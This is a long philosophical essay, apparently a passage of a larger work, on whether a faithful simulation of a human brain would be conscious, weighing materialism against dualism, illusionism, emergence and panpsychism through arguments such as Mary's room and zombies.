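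Electrically stimulating the brain can change a person's experience for a few seconds. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a small current through electrodes on the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. The patient, who was awake, said that Parvizi's face had turned into somebody else's. When the team only pretended to switch on the current, the face stayed the same.

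Anaesthesia shows that experience can vary with brain activity even when outward behaviour doesn't. In a study published in 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding. The team then sent magnetic pulses into the volunteers' brains and recorded the electrical response, which was simple under propofol and xenon but about as complex under ketamine as in someone awake. On waking, the volunteers who had received propofol or xenon had nothing to report, while those who had received ketamine described long, vivid dreams.

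These findings are good evidence that human experience depends on the brain in fine detail, but they do not show that experience is nothing over and above the brain. A property dualist who thinks that laws of nature tie experience to brain activity would predict all of them. Researchers can therefore look for correlations between the brain and experience while suspending judgement about metaphysics, an approach *The measurement of consciousness* describes. *Illuminating consciousness*, a review of the science, still lists dualism and idealism beside physicalism as positions that frame the field.

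The effects of brain damage are harder to explain for someone who believes in a soul. The usual answer is that the soul uses the brain as a listener uses a radio, so damage to the radio spoils the programme without harming the listener. This might explain why the painter could not see colours, but a soul that only received bad signals should still have been able to imagine red. A believer can reply that imagining also requires the brain. But if every particular feature of experience requires the brain, the soul explains very little about experience.

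Materialists also point to past successes of physical explanation. Many biologists once thought that growth and heredity required a special vital force, but chemistry later explained both without one. Materialists think it reasonable to expect a physical explanation of experience too. A dualist can accept this history and reply that it explains what things do, whereas the difficulty about experience is explaining how it feels. The history is therefore strong evidence that science will explain the painter's behaviour, including what he says about colour, but weaker evidence that it will explain his experience, because materialists and dualists dispute whether experience is the same kind of problem.

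### How much the premise contributes

Even if these arguments succeed and materialism is true, it does not follow that a simulated brain would be conscious. Chalmers explains why by separating two questions about the laws that connect the physical world with experience. The first is how strong the connection is. It might be absolutely necessary, so that experience is nothing beyond the physical, or it might be a law like the law of gravity, which could have been different. The second is which physical properties experience is connected to. They might be biochemical, quantum-mechanical or organisational.

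Materialism answers the question about strength, but the claim about simulations needs an answer to the question about properties. If O(x) is the functional organisation of x, at the level of detail that matters and including its present state, then step 3 amounts to

if O(x) = O(y), then E(x) = E(y).

Two things with the same complete physical description must have the same organisation, so this formula implies the earlier one about P. The reverse does not hold, because a brain and a computer might share their organisation but hardly any other physical property, in which case the formula about P would not apply to them.

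Materialism guarantees only that an exact physical copy of a conscious person would be conscious, provided the copy also had the same surroundings and history, if those matter. A computer that stores numbers representing the person's neurons is physically very different from that person. Similarly, the taste of a cake may depend entirely on its ingredients and baking time, but a cook who knows this still doesn't know whether margarine can replace the butter. People who argue that the mind is physical, and that simulating the physics must therefore produce the mind, have skipped the question of whether a computer can replace the neurons.

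Materialism isn't necessary for the conclusion either, since Chalmers reaches it as a property dualist. His neuron-replacement arguments support what he calls nonreductive functionalism, which is compatible with both materialism and property dualism. The arguments start from the observation that he, or some other biological system, is conscious, so they leave open why any organisation comes with experience. A materialist can answer that the organisation and the experience are the same thing, while Chalmers can answer that a law connects them.

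The choice between these answers makes no practical difference to someone worried about whether simulated people could suffer. A materialist functionalist thinks the simulation could not possibly fail to be conscious. Chalmers thinks it could fail only if the laws of nature were different, and nobody will ever run a simulation under different laws.

Materialism does rule out the objection that the simulation can't be conscious because it has no soul, since on a materialist view people have no souls either. As Schwitzgebel notes, if people and machines consist of the same basic stuff, an argument against machine consciousness has to be about how that stuff is arranged.

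### Four positions

Because materialism and the claim about simulations are independent, there are people in all four possible positions.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a materialist, thinks consciousness consists of certain kinds of information processing, so he should expect a simulated brain to be conscious. Schwitzgebel reports that in 2017 Dehaene and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. A faithful brain simulation is a much easier case for his view, because it would carry out all the brain's information processing.

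Godfrey-Smith is a materialist who rejects the argument's conclusion. *Digital Minds*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, lists his theory among those that make conscious computers impossible, along with Block's theory as it stood in 2009. Block has since moved to even odds on whether computers can be conscious. Searle is a more famous critic of the idea that a program could be conscious, but he refused to call himself a materialist.

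Bernardo Kastrup rejects both materialism and the claim that a simulated brain would be conscious. As an idealist, he thinks that reality is fundamentally mental and that matter is how it appears to us. He argues that we have no more reason to expect a mind from a simulated brain than urine on the desk from a simulated kidney.

| | A faithful simulation would be conscious | It would not be conscious |
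|---|---|---|
| Materialist | Dehaene: consciousness is a kind of information processing | Godfrey-Smith: consciousness needs physical activity that a program only models |
| Not a materialist | Chalmers: laws of nature tie experience to organisation | Kastrup: a model of a brain is no more a mind than a model of a kidney is a kidney |

### What philosophers think

In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers around the world who publish in English completed the PhilPapers survey of up to 100 questions. *Survey Results* gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the figures leave out those who skipped a question or didn't know the topic well enough.

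| Question | Main answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% | 1,733 |
| Which theory of consciousness is right? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5% | 1,020 |
| Could an exact physical copy of a person lack experience? | Possible 24%, conceivable but impossible 37%, inconceivable 16% | 1,610 |
| Does Searle's Chinese room understand? | No 67%, yes 18% | 1,031 |
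| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% | 1,092 |
| Would a person survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain? | No 54%, yes 27% | 1,016 |

Eliminativism, in the second row, is the view that there is no such thing as consciousness, and is a close relative of illusionism.

About half of these philosophers accept materialism, but only a third accept functionalism, the materialist theory most favourable to a conscious simulation. The figure for functionalism is similar among philosophers of mind, at 36 per cent according to *Futures with Digital Minds*. None of the questions is directly about whether a simulated brain would be conscious. The last question comes closest, but someone could think that the original person was dead and the emulation was fully conscious.

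In early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* asked directly how likely it is that brain simulations could in principle have experiences. The 67 participants included researchers on AI and digital minds, forecasters and philosophers. Their median estimate was 88 per cent and the mean was 81 per cent. For machine-learning systems, such as language models, the median was 70 per cent. The survey's organisers acknowledge that people who take digital minds seriously were more likely to be in the sample, so these numbers are probably too high to represent experts in general. One participant wondered how anybody could estimate such a thing, and said they judged by how much a system resembles structures known to have a mental life.

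Opinion is less settled among laypeople. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) asked them the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally treated digestion as a physical process, but their answers about consciousness were mixed.

Even a larger majority for materialism would not prove it. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited to the 2020 survey completed it, and those who did had read many of the same books and often studied in the same departments, so their answers are not 1,785 independent judgements. Philosophers of mind also have no record of success that would show how far to trust them, because nobody has ever found out whether a theory of consciousness was right in the way a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. The size of the minority also matters. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch notes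 that a significant number of philosophers reject physicalism, partly because it may seem impossible to capture in physical terms what it is like to see red or be in pain.

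## Arguments that the materialist premise is unproven

Philosophers who doubt materialism usually begin by observing that a complete physical description of a person does not seem to include what that person's experiences feel like. Some conclude that experience is not physical, while others conclude only that nobody has shown it to be physical. Most of their arguments are about ordinary brains, but several apply directly to simulated ones.

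### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, the German philosopher Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives. He enlarges it, keeping its proportions, until a visitor can walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor finds parts pushing on one another, but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that only simple substances, which have no parts, can have perceptions, and that machines therefore cannot.

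Duncan, in *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, says it is unclear how the argument works. Leibniz may simply expect readers to agree that no combination of sizes, shapes and motions could explain a perception. *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* defends another reading, in which the argument is about unity. Leibniz defines a perception as a state that represents many things within a single being, and he thinks a machine, which can be taken apart, is never truly a single being. He also thinks perceptions can occur without consciousness, so the passage is not strictly about experience, although modern philosophers usually apply it to experience.

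The usual reply to Leibniz's mill argument is that inspecting the parts of a thing may not reveal what the whole does. No single wheel, shaft or stone in a real mill is the grinding, but a visitor who followed the grain from the hopper to the sack would understand that the mill grinds. Leibniz himself wrote in a 1702 answer to the philosopher Pierre Bayle that being unable to conceive of something does not prove it impossible unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. If the mill argument is read as one about unity, it does supply such a conflict, but only by assuming that a thing with parts can't have a unified state. Supporters of integrated information theory also start from the unity of experience, but they think a physical system can have that unity if its parts are connected in the right way.

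Someone walking among the clerks of a hand-run simulation, like Leibniz's visitor, would see people reading numbers, writing down other numbers and talking into radios, but wouldn't find a headache anywhere. A visitor to the enlarged brain of someone with a headache wouldn't find one either, just as the microbe-sized traveller in a human brain found no sign of intelligence. This thought experiment is therefore no reason to think that a brain produces experience and a crowd does not. Anyone who finds it convincing should draw Leibniz's conclusion about both.

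The reply leaves one difficulty. A visitor who understood every part of the mill and how the parts fit together could see that it must grind, but it is much less clear that a visitor who understood the whole brain could see that it must produce pain.

### The explanatory gap and the hard problem

*Materialism and Qualia* (Levine, 1983) calls this difficulty the explanatory gap and illustrates it by comparing pain with heat. Before scientists discovered what heat is, people knew it by what it does, such as expanding the mercury in a thermometer and making some gases rise. Heat turned out to be the motion of molecules, and physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules do these things. Once we understand that, nothing about heat is left to explain except why it feels as it does, which Levine counts as part of the problem about experience.

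Suppose that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that philosophers traditionally use as a stand-in for whatever physical state goes with pain. This would explain how a pinprick makes someone pull their hand away, but not why the pinprick hurts rather than itches. Levine adds that we can just as easily imagine the brain process behind seeing red going with the experience of green. Functionalists face the same difficulty, because we can still ask why a state with the causes and effects of pain should feel the way pain does.

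Levine considers the possibility that the link between brain states and experience has no explanation. Physicists do not derive the strength of gravity from any deeper law, and few people find that troubling. But Levine thinks it would be odd for a basic, unexplained fact of nature to appear only in systems as highly organised as brains. Materialism, as he understands it, implies that whatever happens at that level should be explainable by what happens at lower levels.

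Chalmers makes a similar point in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), where he separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems include how a brain tells stimuli apart, directs attention and reports on its own states. They may take a century or two to solve, but scientists know that solving them means finding the mechanism that performs each function. For example, biologists explained how DNA acts as a gene by showing how it stores hereditary information and passes it on, because a gene is just whatever does that job. The hard problem is why any of the brain's processing comes with experience.

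Chalmers's example is a 1990 theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who proposed that consciousness depends on groups of neurons oscillating together at 35 to 75 cycles per second. The oscillations might explain how the brain combines an object's colour with its shape after processing them separately. He objects that the theory does not explain why the combined information should be felt. In an interview Chalmers quotes, Koch suggested leaving subjective feelings aside for now, because they might not have a scientific solution.

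Materialists reply that the explanatory gap does not show that experience is separate from the brain. If pain is a certain brain state, there is no connection between two things to explain. Someone who hears that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask for evidence, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was always where Clemens was. Levine agrees that his argument does not show that materialism is false. *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’* lists him and McGinn among those who deny that dualism follows from the gap, and Chalmers among those who think it does. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, Levine has since become more doubtful that materialists can ever give the explanation he asked for, and has moved towards the view that experience is basic.

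The reply is logically sound, but it does not help us find out which identity is true. Levine imagines aliens with hydraulic nervous systems, in which valves open whenever C-fibres would fire in us. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel none. Or it might be a broader physical kind that includes both firing fibres and opening valves. Everything we know from our own case fits both hypotheses. If we knew why firing C-fibres hurt, we could check whether the valves had the feature responsible, but we don't know why, and this is the explanatory gap.

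The same is true of simulated neurons. A materialist may be right that pain is a physical state but still not know whether a computer or a crowd of clerks can be in that kind of state. The gap is therefore a more serious problem for step 3 of the argument about simulation than for step 1. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips is an attempt to avoid this problem by working out which systems have experiences without first explaining why any of them do.

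### Mary and the colour red

The philosopher Frank Jackson tried to show that materialism is false, not just that it leaves something unexplained. *The Qualia Problem* (Jackson, 1982) begins with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time, even after someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded. Fred says that the two groups differ in colour as much as yellow differs from blue. Jackson argues that scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour looks like to him.

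Jackson's more famous example is Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* notes that Howard Robinson published a similar example in the same year, about a deaf scientist who knows all the physical facts about hearing.

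MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines*, a set of course notes, divides the argument into steps, roughly as follows.

1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts.
2. If materialism is true, she therefore knows, or can work out, all the facts.
3. On her release she learns something that she could not have known in the room.
4. What she learns is a fact.
5. So materialism is false.

Jackson counts facts about functional roles as physical facts, so the argument applies to functionalism too. Mary could study every number in a faithful simulation of someone looking at a tomato and still not know what the simulated person's experience was like, if there was any.

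Some materialists, including David Lewis, deny step 4. They say that Mary gains only the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. Someone who has read every book about cycling still has to learn to ride, but learning to ride doesn't teach them a fact that the books left out. Mary does gain these abilities, but she seems to gain something more. When she looks at a tomato, she can think, "So this is what other people have been seeing", and that thought, unlike an ability, seems to be true or false.

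Other materialists accept that Mary gains new knowledge but say it is about a fact she already knew. Similarly, a child who knows there is water in a glass may later learn to think of it as H₂O, though the substance is the same. On this view, Mary already knew about the brain state people are in when they see red, and having been in that state herself, she can now think about it in a new way.

A dualist can object that people first recognised water by its appearance and taste, so learning that it is H₂O connects two different sets of features. If Mary's new concept picks out her brain state by how it feels, then that feel seems to be a further feature her textbooks left out. Materialists answer that the concept picks out the state directly, much as a person can point at something without describing it. This answer is better than the appeal to abilities because it explains why Mary would be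 surprised even if materialism were true, but it does not show that materialism is true.

Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute dualism as well. If Mary's lectures had covered every fact about a non-physical mind, she still would not have known what red looked like. Jackson answered that dualists can deny that black-and-white lectures could teach her every such fact. Materialists can then ask why lectures should be able to teach her every physical fact.

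It is also hard to judge what Mary could work out. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *There's Something About Mary*, a book about the argument, points out that even all the physical facts about other people would be an enormous amount for one person to know. Nobody has met anyone who knew nearly that much, so our confidence that she would be surprised is partly a guess about a mind very unlike our own.

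Jackson later gave up the argument, a change also covered in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he explains that seeing red leaves a memory trace, which lets people know what red looks like when they aren't seeing it. A false memory trace would work equally well, so Mary would not strictly have to see red to know what it is like. He also thinks that the change in Mary has a complete physical explanation. He then applies a rough rule that people's opinions should not go beyond what is needed to best explain how they came to hold them. Physical causes are enough to explain what Mary comes to believe, so by this rule she has no good reason to believe in anything nonphysical.

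Jackson also tries to explain why the argument seemed so convincing. He suggests that sensory experience gives us complicated information about relations and functions inside us at a glance, whereas we have to put together equally complicated information, such as evidence that a drug slows a disease, from many places. Because it comes at a glance, the sensory information seems to be about a simple quality, like the roundness of a ball. No simple physical quality fits, so people conclude that the quality must be non-physical.

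Jackson's argument from causes is strong against the view he used to hold, that qualia are non-physical and have no effects. On that view, he would have written his 1982 paper even if he had never had qualia. The argument is weaker against other dualists. Those who think that experiences can move the body will deny that the change in Mary has a complete physical explanation. Others will say that people know their own experiences directly, rather than through their effects on memory.

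### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a person but has no experiences. The silicon Robot in Chalmers's replacement argument, by contrast, shares only a person's organisation. Chalmers used zombies to argue against materialism in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. Let P be a complete physical description of our world, and let Q be a truth about experience, such as the fact that someone has a headache.

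1. We can conceive of a world in which P is true and Q is false.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible. **(Critics dispute this step most.)**
3. If such a world is possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

Step 3 follows from materialism, which holds that copying every physical fact would also copy every headache. "Possible" here includes things that our laws of nature rule out. Chalmers thinks that zombies probably could not exist in our universe, so his argument, even if it succeeds, gives no reason to expect a simulated brain to be a zombie.

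Dennett rejects step 1. He thinks that people who claim to imagine a zombie underestimate the task and imagine something simpler. A zombie would complain of headaches, worry about whether other people saw the same colours, and perhaps write a book about consciousness, all because of brain processes that also occur in us. Dennett thinks that anyone who kept this in mind would find nothing that the zombie lacked. Most philosophers do not reject step 1. The most common answer in the 2020 PhilPapers survey was that zombies are conceivable but impossible.

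Philosophers who give that answer reject step 2. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians could conceive of a counterexample to it, although none was possible. A defender of the zombie argument can reply that the idea of a counterexample would eventually have led to a contradiction, whereas the idea of zombies never would. But this makes step 1 harder to establish, because nobody has thought about zombies for long enough to be sure that the idea contains no contradiction.

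Heat is a better comparison than Fermat's theorem, because nobody could have discovered by pure reasoning that heat is the motion of molecules. Kripke (1980) argued in *Naming and Necessity* that if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else, because the two are the same thing. Yet we seem able to imagine molecules moving without heat. Kripke's explanation is that we are really imagining moving molecules that do not *feel* hot, perhaps because nobody has the right kind of nerves. That is possible even if heat is the motion of molecules.

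We cannot explain away zombies in this way. If someone's C-fibres fire but they feel no pain, they are not in pain, because pain is nothing apart from how it feels. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on Kripke (2011) identify this as the crucial difference between the two cases. It was a problem for early identity theorists, who thought that pain was a brain state but might have been something else. *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015) explains that they said the same of heat and lightning, and that Kripke thought they were wrong about all three.

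Levine points out that Kripke's reasoning also applies to functionalism. If being in pain *is* being in a certain functional state, then anything in that state must be in pain, including Block's nation of China. The mere possibility of a painless nation in that state would refute functionalism, even if no such nation could exist under our laws of nature. Chalmers avoids this problem because he claims only that, under those laws, systems with the same organisation have the same experiences.

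Identity theorists have tried to answer Kripke by defending the comparison with heat. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* takes this approach, but presents the defence as removing an objection to identity theory, not as a direct argument for it.

Materialists can give a more promising answer by accepting that pain differs from heat and explaining in another way why we can imagine zombies. People form one concept of pain by having pains and another by studying nerves. Neither concept contains the other, so nobody can get from one to the other by reasoning alone. We could therefore imagine the brain state without the pain even if they were the same thing. If this is right, we would expect to be able to imagine zombies whether or not materialism was true, so our ability to imagine them is very weak evidence that they are possible.

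The philosopher Richard Brown uses the same reasoning against dualism. We also seem able to conceive of an exact, purely physical copy of a person that has all that person's experiences. If whatever we can conceive of is possible, then such a creature is possible, and Brown argues that dualism is therefore false. A dualist can reply that we only think we can conceive of this creature, but a materialist can say the same about zombies. The zombie argument can therefore persuade only people who already find zombies easier to imagine than Brown's creature.

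### Illusionism

Illusionists reply that there are no qualia to explain. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to allow for psychic forces. They could look for a known force, such as electromagnetism, that would explain it. Or they could assume it was a trick and try to find out how the person did it. Frankish recommends taking the third approach to consciousness.

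Frankish thinks people can detect some of what goes on in their own brains, but only in a partial and distorted way, and that they misrepresent complicated physical states as simple felt qualities. He borrows Dennett's analogy of a computer screen, where the files and folders a user drags about correspond only very loosely to what is happening inside the machine. The picture is useful because it leaves out the details. The analogy is imperfect because, unlike a computer, the brain has no user looking at a screen.

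If illusionists are right, all the arguments above fail. Red has no felt quality for Mary to learn about, and a zombie would lack nothing that we have. What Frankish calls the illusion problem, explaining why people are so sure they have qualia, replaces the hard problem. This is a question about what brains do, so it is one of Chalmers's easy problems.

Many people find illusionism absurd because, as Kripke argued about pain, someone who seems to be in agony surely is in agony, even though someone who seems to see water in a desert may be wrong. Frankish would answer that a person seems to be in agony when their brain represents them as having a certain felt quality and disposes them to judge that they have it, so "seems" does not refer to a feeling here. He insists that these representations must not have felt qualities of their own, or the explanation would be circular.

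This position is consistent, and it is hard to argue against without simply insisting that qualia exist. But accepting it means giving up a belief that people hold more firmly than almost any other, in return for an explanation that is still missing. Frankish does not explain in detail how the illusion arises, and aims only to show that an explanation is worth looking for. As some evidence that we can be wrong about our own experience, he cites change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes in a scene, but that is a much smaller error than being wrong about whether anything ever hurts.

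Materialists can also say that felt qualities are real and physical, and that people are wrong only in thinking that these qualities are private or indescribable, or that no one can be mistaken about their own. Frankish calls this view weak illusionism. He doubts that its supporters can say what a felt quality is without either denying that it exists, as he does, or making it impossible to explain physically. Its supporters have not clearly answered him, but they do not have to deny that anyone is in pain.

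### What would count as proof

None of these arguments refutes materialism, since each has a reply that a reasonable person could accept. Critics can still call it unproven, but "unproven" could mean several things.

If "unproven" means that nobody has derived materialism from premises beyond all doubt, the charge is true but unimportant, because the same goes for every theory about the world. If it means that no experiment supports materialism over its rivals, the charge is partly true. Evidence from brain damage and anaesthesia counts against souls but not against property dualism, and nobody has thought of an experiment that would distinguish property dualism from materialism. Materialism is plainly unproven by the standard of Levine, who would ask for an explanation of why a certain physical state feels as it does.

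Materialists can reply that this standard is too demanding. Astronomers concluded that the morning star and the evening star were the same planet because one planet explained all the sightings more simply than two. They did not have to explain why the morning star was the evening star. In the causal argument for materialism, materialists similarly infer that people's headaches are part of what goes on in their brains because this best explains what people do. This is a respectable way to support an identity, but its strength depends on how much weight one gives to simplicity.

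The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Jackson's "Mind and Illusion" opens by saying that most philosophers who have to choose between science and intuition choose science. Jackson is confident enough in the case for materialism to conclude that the arguments against it go wrong somewhere, even before he has found where. Chalmers starts from the claim that we know nothing more intimately than conscious experience. He treats experience as something a theory has to account for, not as an intuition that can be rejected in favor of a theory.

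It would be fairer to expect reasons both from people who say that experience is physical and from people who say that it isn't. Those who say only that the question is open have less to defend, but they cannot then assume that experience is non-physical and conclude that a simulated brain would lack it.

The lack of a proof is strong evidence against materialism only if materialism, were it true, would probably have been proven by now. Similarly, a failed search of a kitchen is strong evidence that it contains no elephant, but very weak evidence that it doesn't contain a particular grain of salt. Brains are extremely complicated, and scientists have studied them in detail for only a little over a century, so a physical explanation of experience, if there is one, could easily take much longer to find. Some philosophers, including McGinn, suspect that humans are not equipped to find it.

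Suppose someone starts out 60 per cent confident in materialism. They think that if it is true, there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody would have explained experience by now, and that if it is false, this was certain. By Bayes's rule, the lack of an explanation should reduce their confidence to

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.57,

or about 57 per cent. Someone who thought that neuroscience should have succeeded long ago would put the 90 per cent much lower, and their confidence would fall further.

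Even then, their opinion about simulated brains might hardly change. If they think that a faithful simulation has a 50 per cent chance of being conscious if materialism is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false, for example, taking the missing explanation into account might lower their overall estimate only from 42 per cent to about 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why doubts about materialism cannot settle whether the simulation would be conscious. The answer also depends on what experience is, and what it is correlated with, if materialism is false.

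## If experience does not come from matter

The main alternatives to materialism have different implications for simulated brains. If Chalmers's property dualism is right, a faithful simulation would feel everything the original person felt. Other views rule this out or leave it open.

### Two kinds of emergence

Many people who doubt that physics can explain experience still say that experience "emerges" from the brain. They may mean either of two things, which Chalmers (2002) distinguishes in *Varieties of Emergence*. Something is weakly emergent if it follows from facts about its parts, even if it surprises us. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, but anyone who knew how each driver reacts to the car in front could work out that this would happen. Something is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about its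 parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear example of strong emergence.

The philosopher C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), made a similar distinction by contrasting a clock with silver chloride. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict its behavior from the arrangement of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. But as far as anyone then knew, no one could predict the properties of silver chloride from any study of silver, chlorine and their other compounds. Quantum mechanics soon weakened this example by explaining how atoms bond.

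Broad's other example has lasted better. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry depends only on how particles are arranged, the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia and its effects on the nerves of a human nose. But like Mary in her black-and-white room, the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like.

Materialism can be true if experience is weakly emergent, but if experience is strongly emergent, nature must contain an extra law that links it to brains. Broad thought that chemists could learn the law for silver chloride only from samples of silver chloride, and could extend it only to further samples. If the law for experience is like that, what we know about brains supports predictions only about other brains. It gives us no reason to expect experience in a computer or a crowd, or to rule it out.

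A post on the physics blog Backreaction (2020) argues that strong emergence contradicts the standard model, physicists' well-tested theory of particles, because strongly emergent objects would have to behave in ways the theory forbids. This is a good objection to strongly emergent *behaviour*, such as a conscious brain moving ions in ways that the laws for ions don't allow, but it doesn't apply to a strongly emergent *quality* that accompanies physical events without changing them. A simulation based only on the laws for particles will eventually do something a brain would not if brains have emergent behaviour. If they have only an emergent quality, the simulation will behave correctly whether or not it has that quality too.

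### Strawson's argument against emergence

The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in *Realistic Monism* (2006) that experience could not emerge from matter that wholly lacked it.

1. Experience is real, and everything real is physical.
2. If something emerges from its parts, something about the parts must account for it.
3. Nothing about parts that are wholly without experience could account for experience.
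4. So at least some of the basic parts of matter already involve experience.

Liquidity meets the condition in step 2 because we can describe both molecules and liquids in terms of size, shape, charge and motion. We have no such common terms for describing particles and pain. Strawson compares the emergence of experience to building an object that takes up space from points that don't. He says that if nothing about the parts accounted for the result, each new experience would be a miracle, yet one that happened with perfect regularity.

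The usual reply is that vitalists, who believed in a vital force, once said the same about life and were wrong. Strawson answers that, apart from what living things feel, life consists of processes such as growth and digestion, which chemistry and physics can explain. If a machine assembled a copy of a child atom by atom, scientists could explain in detail how the copy's body worked, but not what the copy felt. He adds that many thinkers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries regarded animal bodies as machines and still found experience baffling.

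This answer shows that the two cases differ, but it does not establish step 3. The vitalists were also sure that nothing about lifeless parts could account for life, and that was because they knew too little chemistry. Strawson himself calls the thought behind step 3 an "unargued intuition". He is also willing to accept that the basic properties of matter have no explanation, so a dualist can ask why a basic law connecting matter with experience should need one.

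### Laws that link experience to matter

Property dualists accept such laws. When nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, Maxwell and others added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to the list of basic things. Citing this precedent, Chalmers proposes adding experience to the list, along with laws that determine which physical processes it accompanies. These laws would supplement physics without interfering with it.

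Chalmers proposes the principle of organisational invariance, which he applies even to systems made of water pipes or an entire population. But property dualism itself does not specify the laws. The table shows how the answer changes with the law, assuming both simulations have the brain's organisation.

| What experience accompanies | Computer simulation | Hand-run simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation of the brain's neurons | Conscious | Conscious |
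| The same organisation, running at roughly the brain's speed | Conscious if fast enough | Not conscious |
| The electrochemistry of nerve cells | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Special quantum states in the brain | Not conscious on an ordinary computer | Not conscious |

Nobody can test these laws by observing experience from outside. Chalmers would choose between them by how simple they are and how well they fit what each of us knows from our own case. He thinks we know, for example, that experience has the same structure as the information the brain uses to control behaviour. The colours we see vary in three ways (hue, saturation and brightness), and the visual system analyses light along three axes. A faithful simulation would process colour along the same three axes. This gives some support to the first law in the table, but all the evidence comes from brains, where electrochemistry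 does the processing, so it fits the third law just as well.

### Souls

Substance dualists think a person has a soul, or non-physical mind, as well as a body. In the most familiar version, which goes back to Descartes, the soul and the brain affect each other. A pinprick changes the brain, which causes the soul to feel pain, and the soul's decision to pull the hand away then changes the brain.

A simulation of the brain alone would leave out the soul's effects, so neurons that the soul would have made fire would not fire in the simulation. The simulated person might never manage to choose from a menu, or might never speak. This kind of dualism therefore contradicts step 2 of the argument, at least for a simulation that includes only the brain, and researchers could test it.

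Suppose, for illustration, that the soul adds one spike to every hundred that a certain neuron would have fired anyway. If spikes occur at random, a count of n spikes typically varies by about √n, while the soul would add n ÷ 100. The extra spikes would amount to five times the random variation when

n ÷ 100 = 5√n, so n = 250,000.

At five spikes a second, that would take about 14 hours of recording. Predicting the neuron's normal rate to much better than one per cent would be harder, and no existing simulation can do it. The physiological evidence behind the causal argument for materialism does not rule out effects this small, because nobody has looked for them throughout a working brain.

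If researchers found such an effect and it followed regular rules, programmers could add those rules to the simulation. It would then behave like the person again, but without the person's soul. A dualist would have to decide whether the simulation could have a soul of its own.

*Defending Why We're More than Machines* (Mind Matters, 2023), written by a substance dualist, concludes that if the soul is the basis of human consciousness, machines probably cannot be conscious as we are. Alan Turing (1950) considered a similar objection, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul and God has given souls to humans but not to machines. He replied that this puts a limit on God's power. He argued that God could surely give a soul to an elephant, though perhaps only after a mutation had given it a brain good enough to use one, and that the same might be true of a machine. People who built such a machine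 would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents do, because they would only be providing "mansions for the souls".

Turing called this reply speculation and said that theological arguments did not impress him much. The reply shows that a believer in souls need not think conscious machines are impossible, but it gives no reason to expect God to put a soul in one. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010) argues that the theological objection is stronger than Turing thought.

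In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, the philosopher Brian Cutter argues that if humans have souls and people eventually build machines with general intelligence, we should give at least middling odds that some future AI systems will have souls too. One of his arguments compares such systems with intelligent aliens. A dualist who met friendly, talkative aliens would presumably think that they had souls, whatever their bodies were like. The other relies on a conjecture that a physical system receives a soul whenever its structure allows it to work with one.

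A faithful brain simulation needs random numbers to stand in for the brain's noise. If clerks ran the simulation by hand and rolled dice to get these numbers, a soul could act on the dice. It would otherwise seem to have nothing to do in a simulation, since engineers design digital circuits to ignore small disturbances and conscientious clerks follow their rules exactly. A soul acting on dice is far-fetched, but no more so than a soul acting on ions in a brain. A dualist who accepts Cutter's conjecture cannot dismiss even the hand-run simulation without saying what its structure lacks.

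### Panpsychism and the combination problem

Strawson's argument leads him to panpsychism. He also relies on a point that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington made in the 1920s. Physics describes matter by its structure and its effects on instruments, but leaves open what matter is like in itself. The only matter we know in any other way is our own brains, and we find experience there. Eddington thought it rather silly to assume that matter is by nature unlike thought and then wonder where thought comes from.

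If panpsychists are right, transistors, paper and pencil marks all contain some very simple kind of experience. But so does a brick, and few panpsychists think a brick has a point of view. For a simulated person to have a headache, a single mind would have to feel all of it, and trillions of separate, simple experiences would not be enough.

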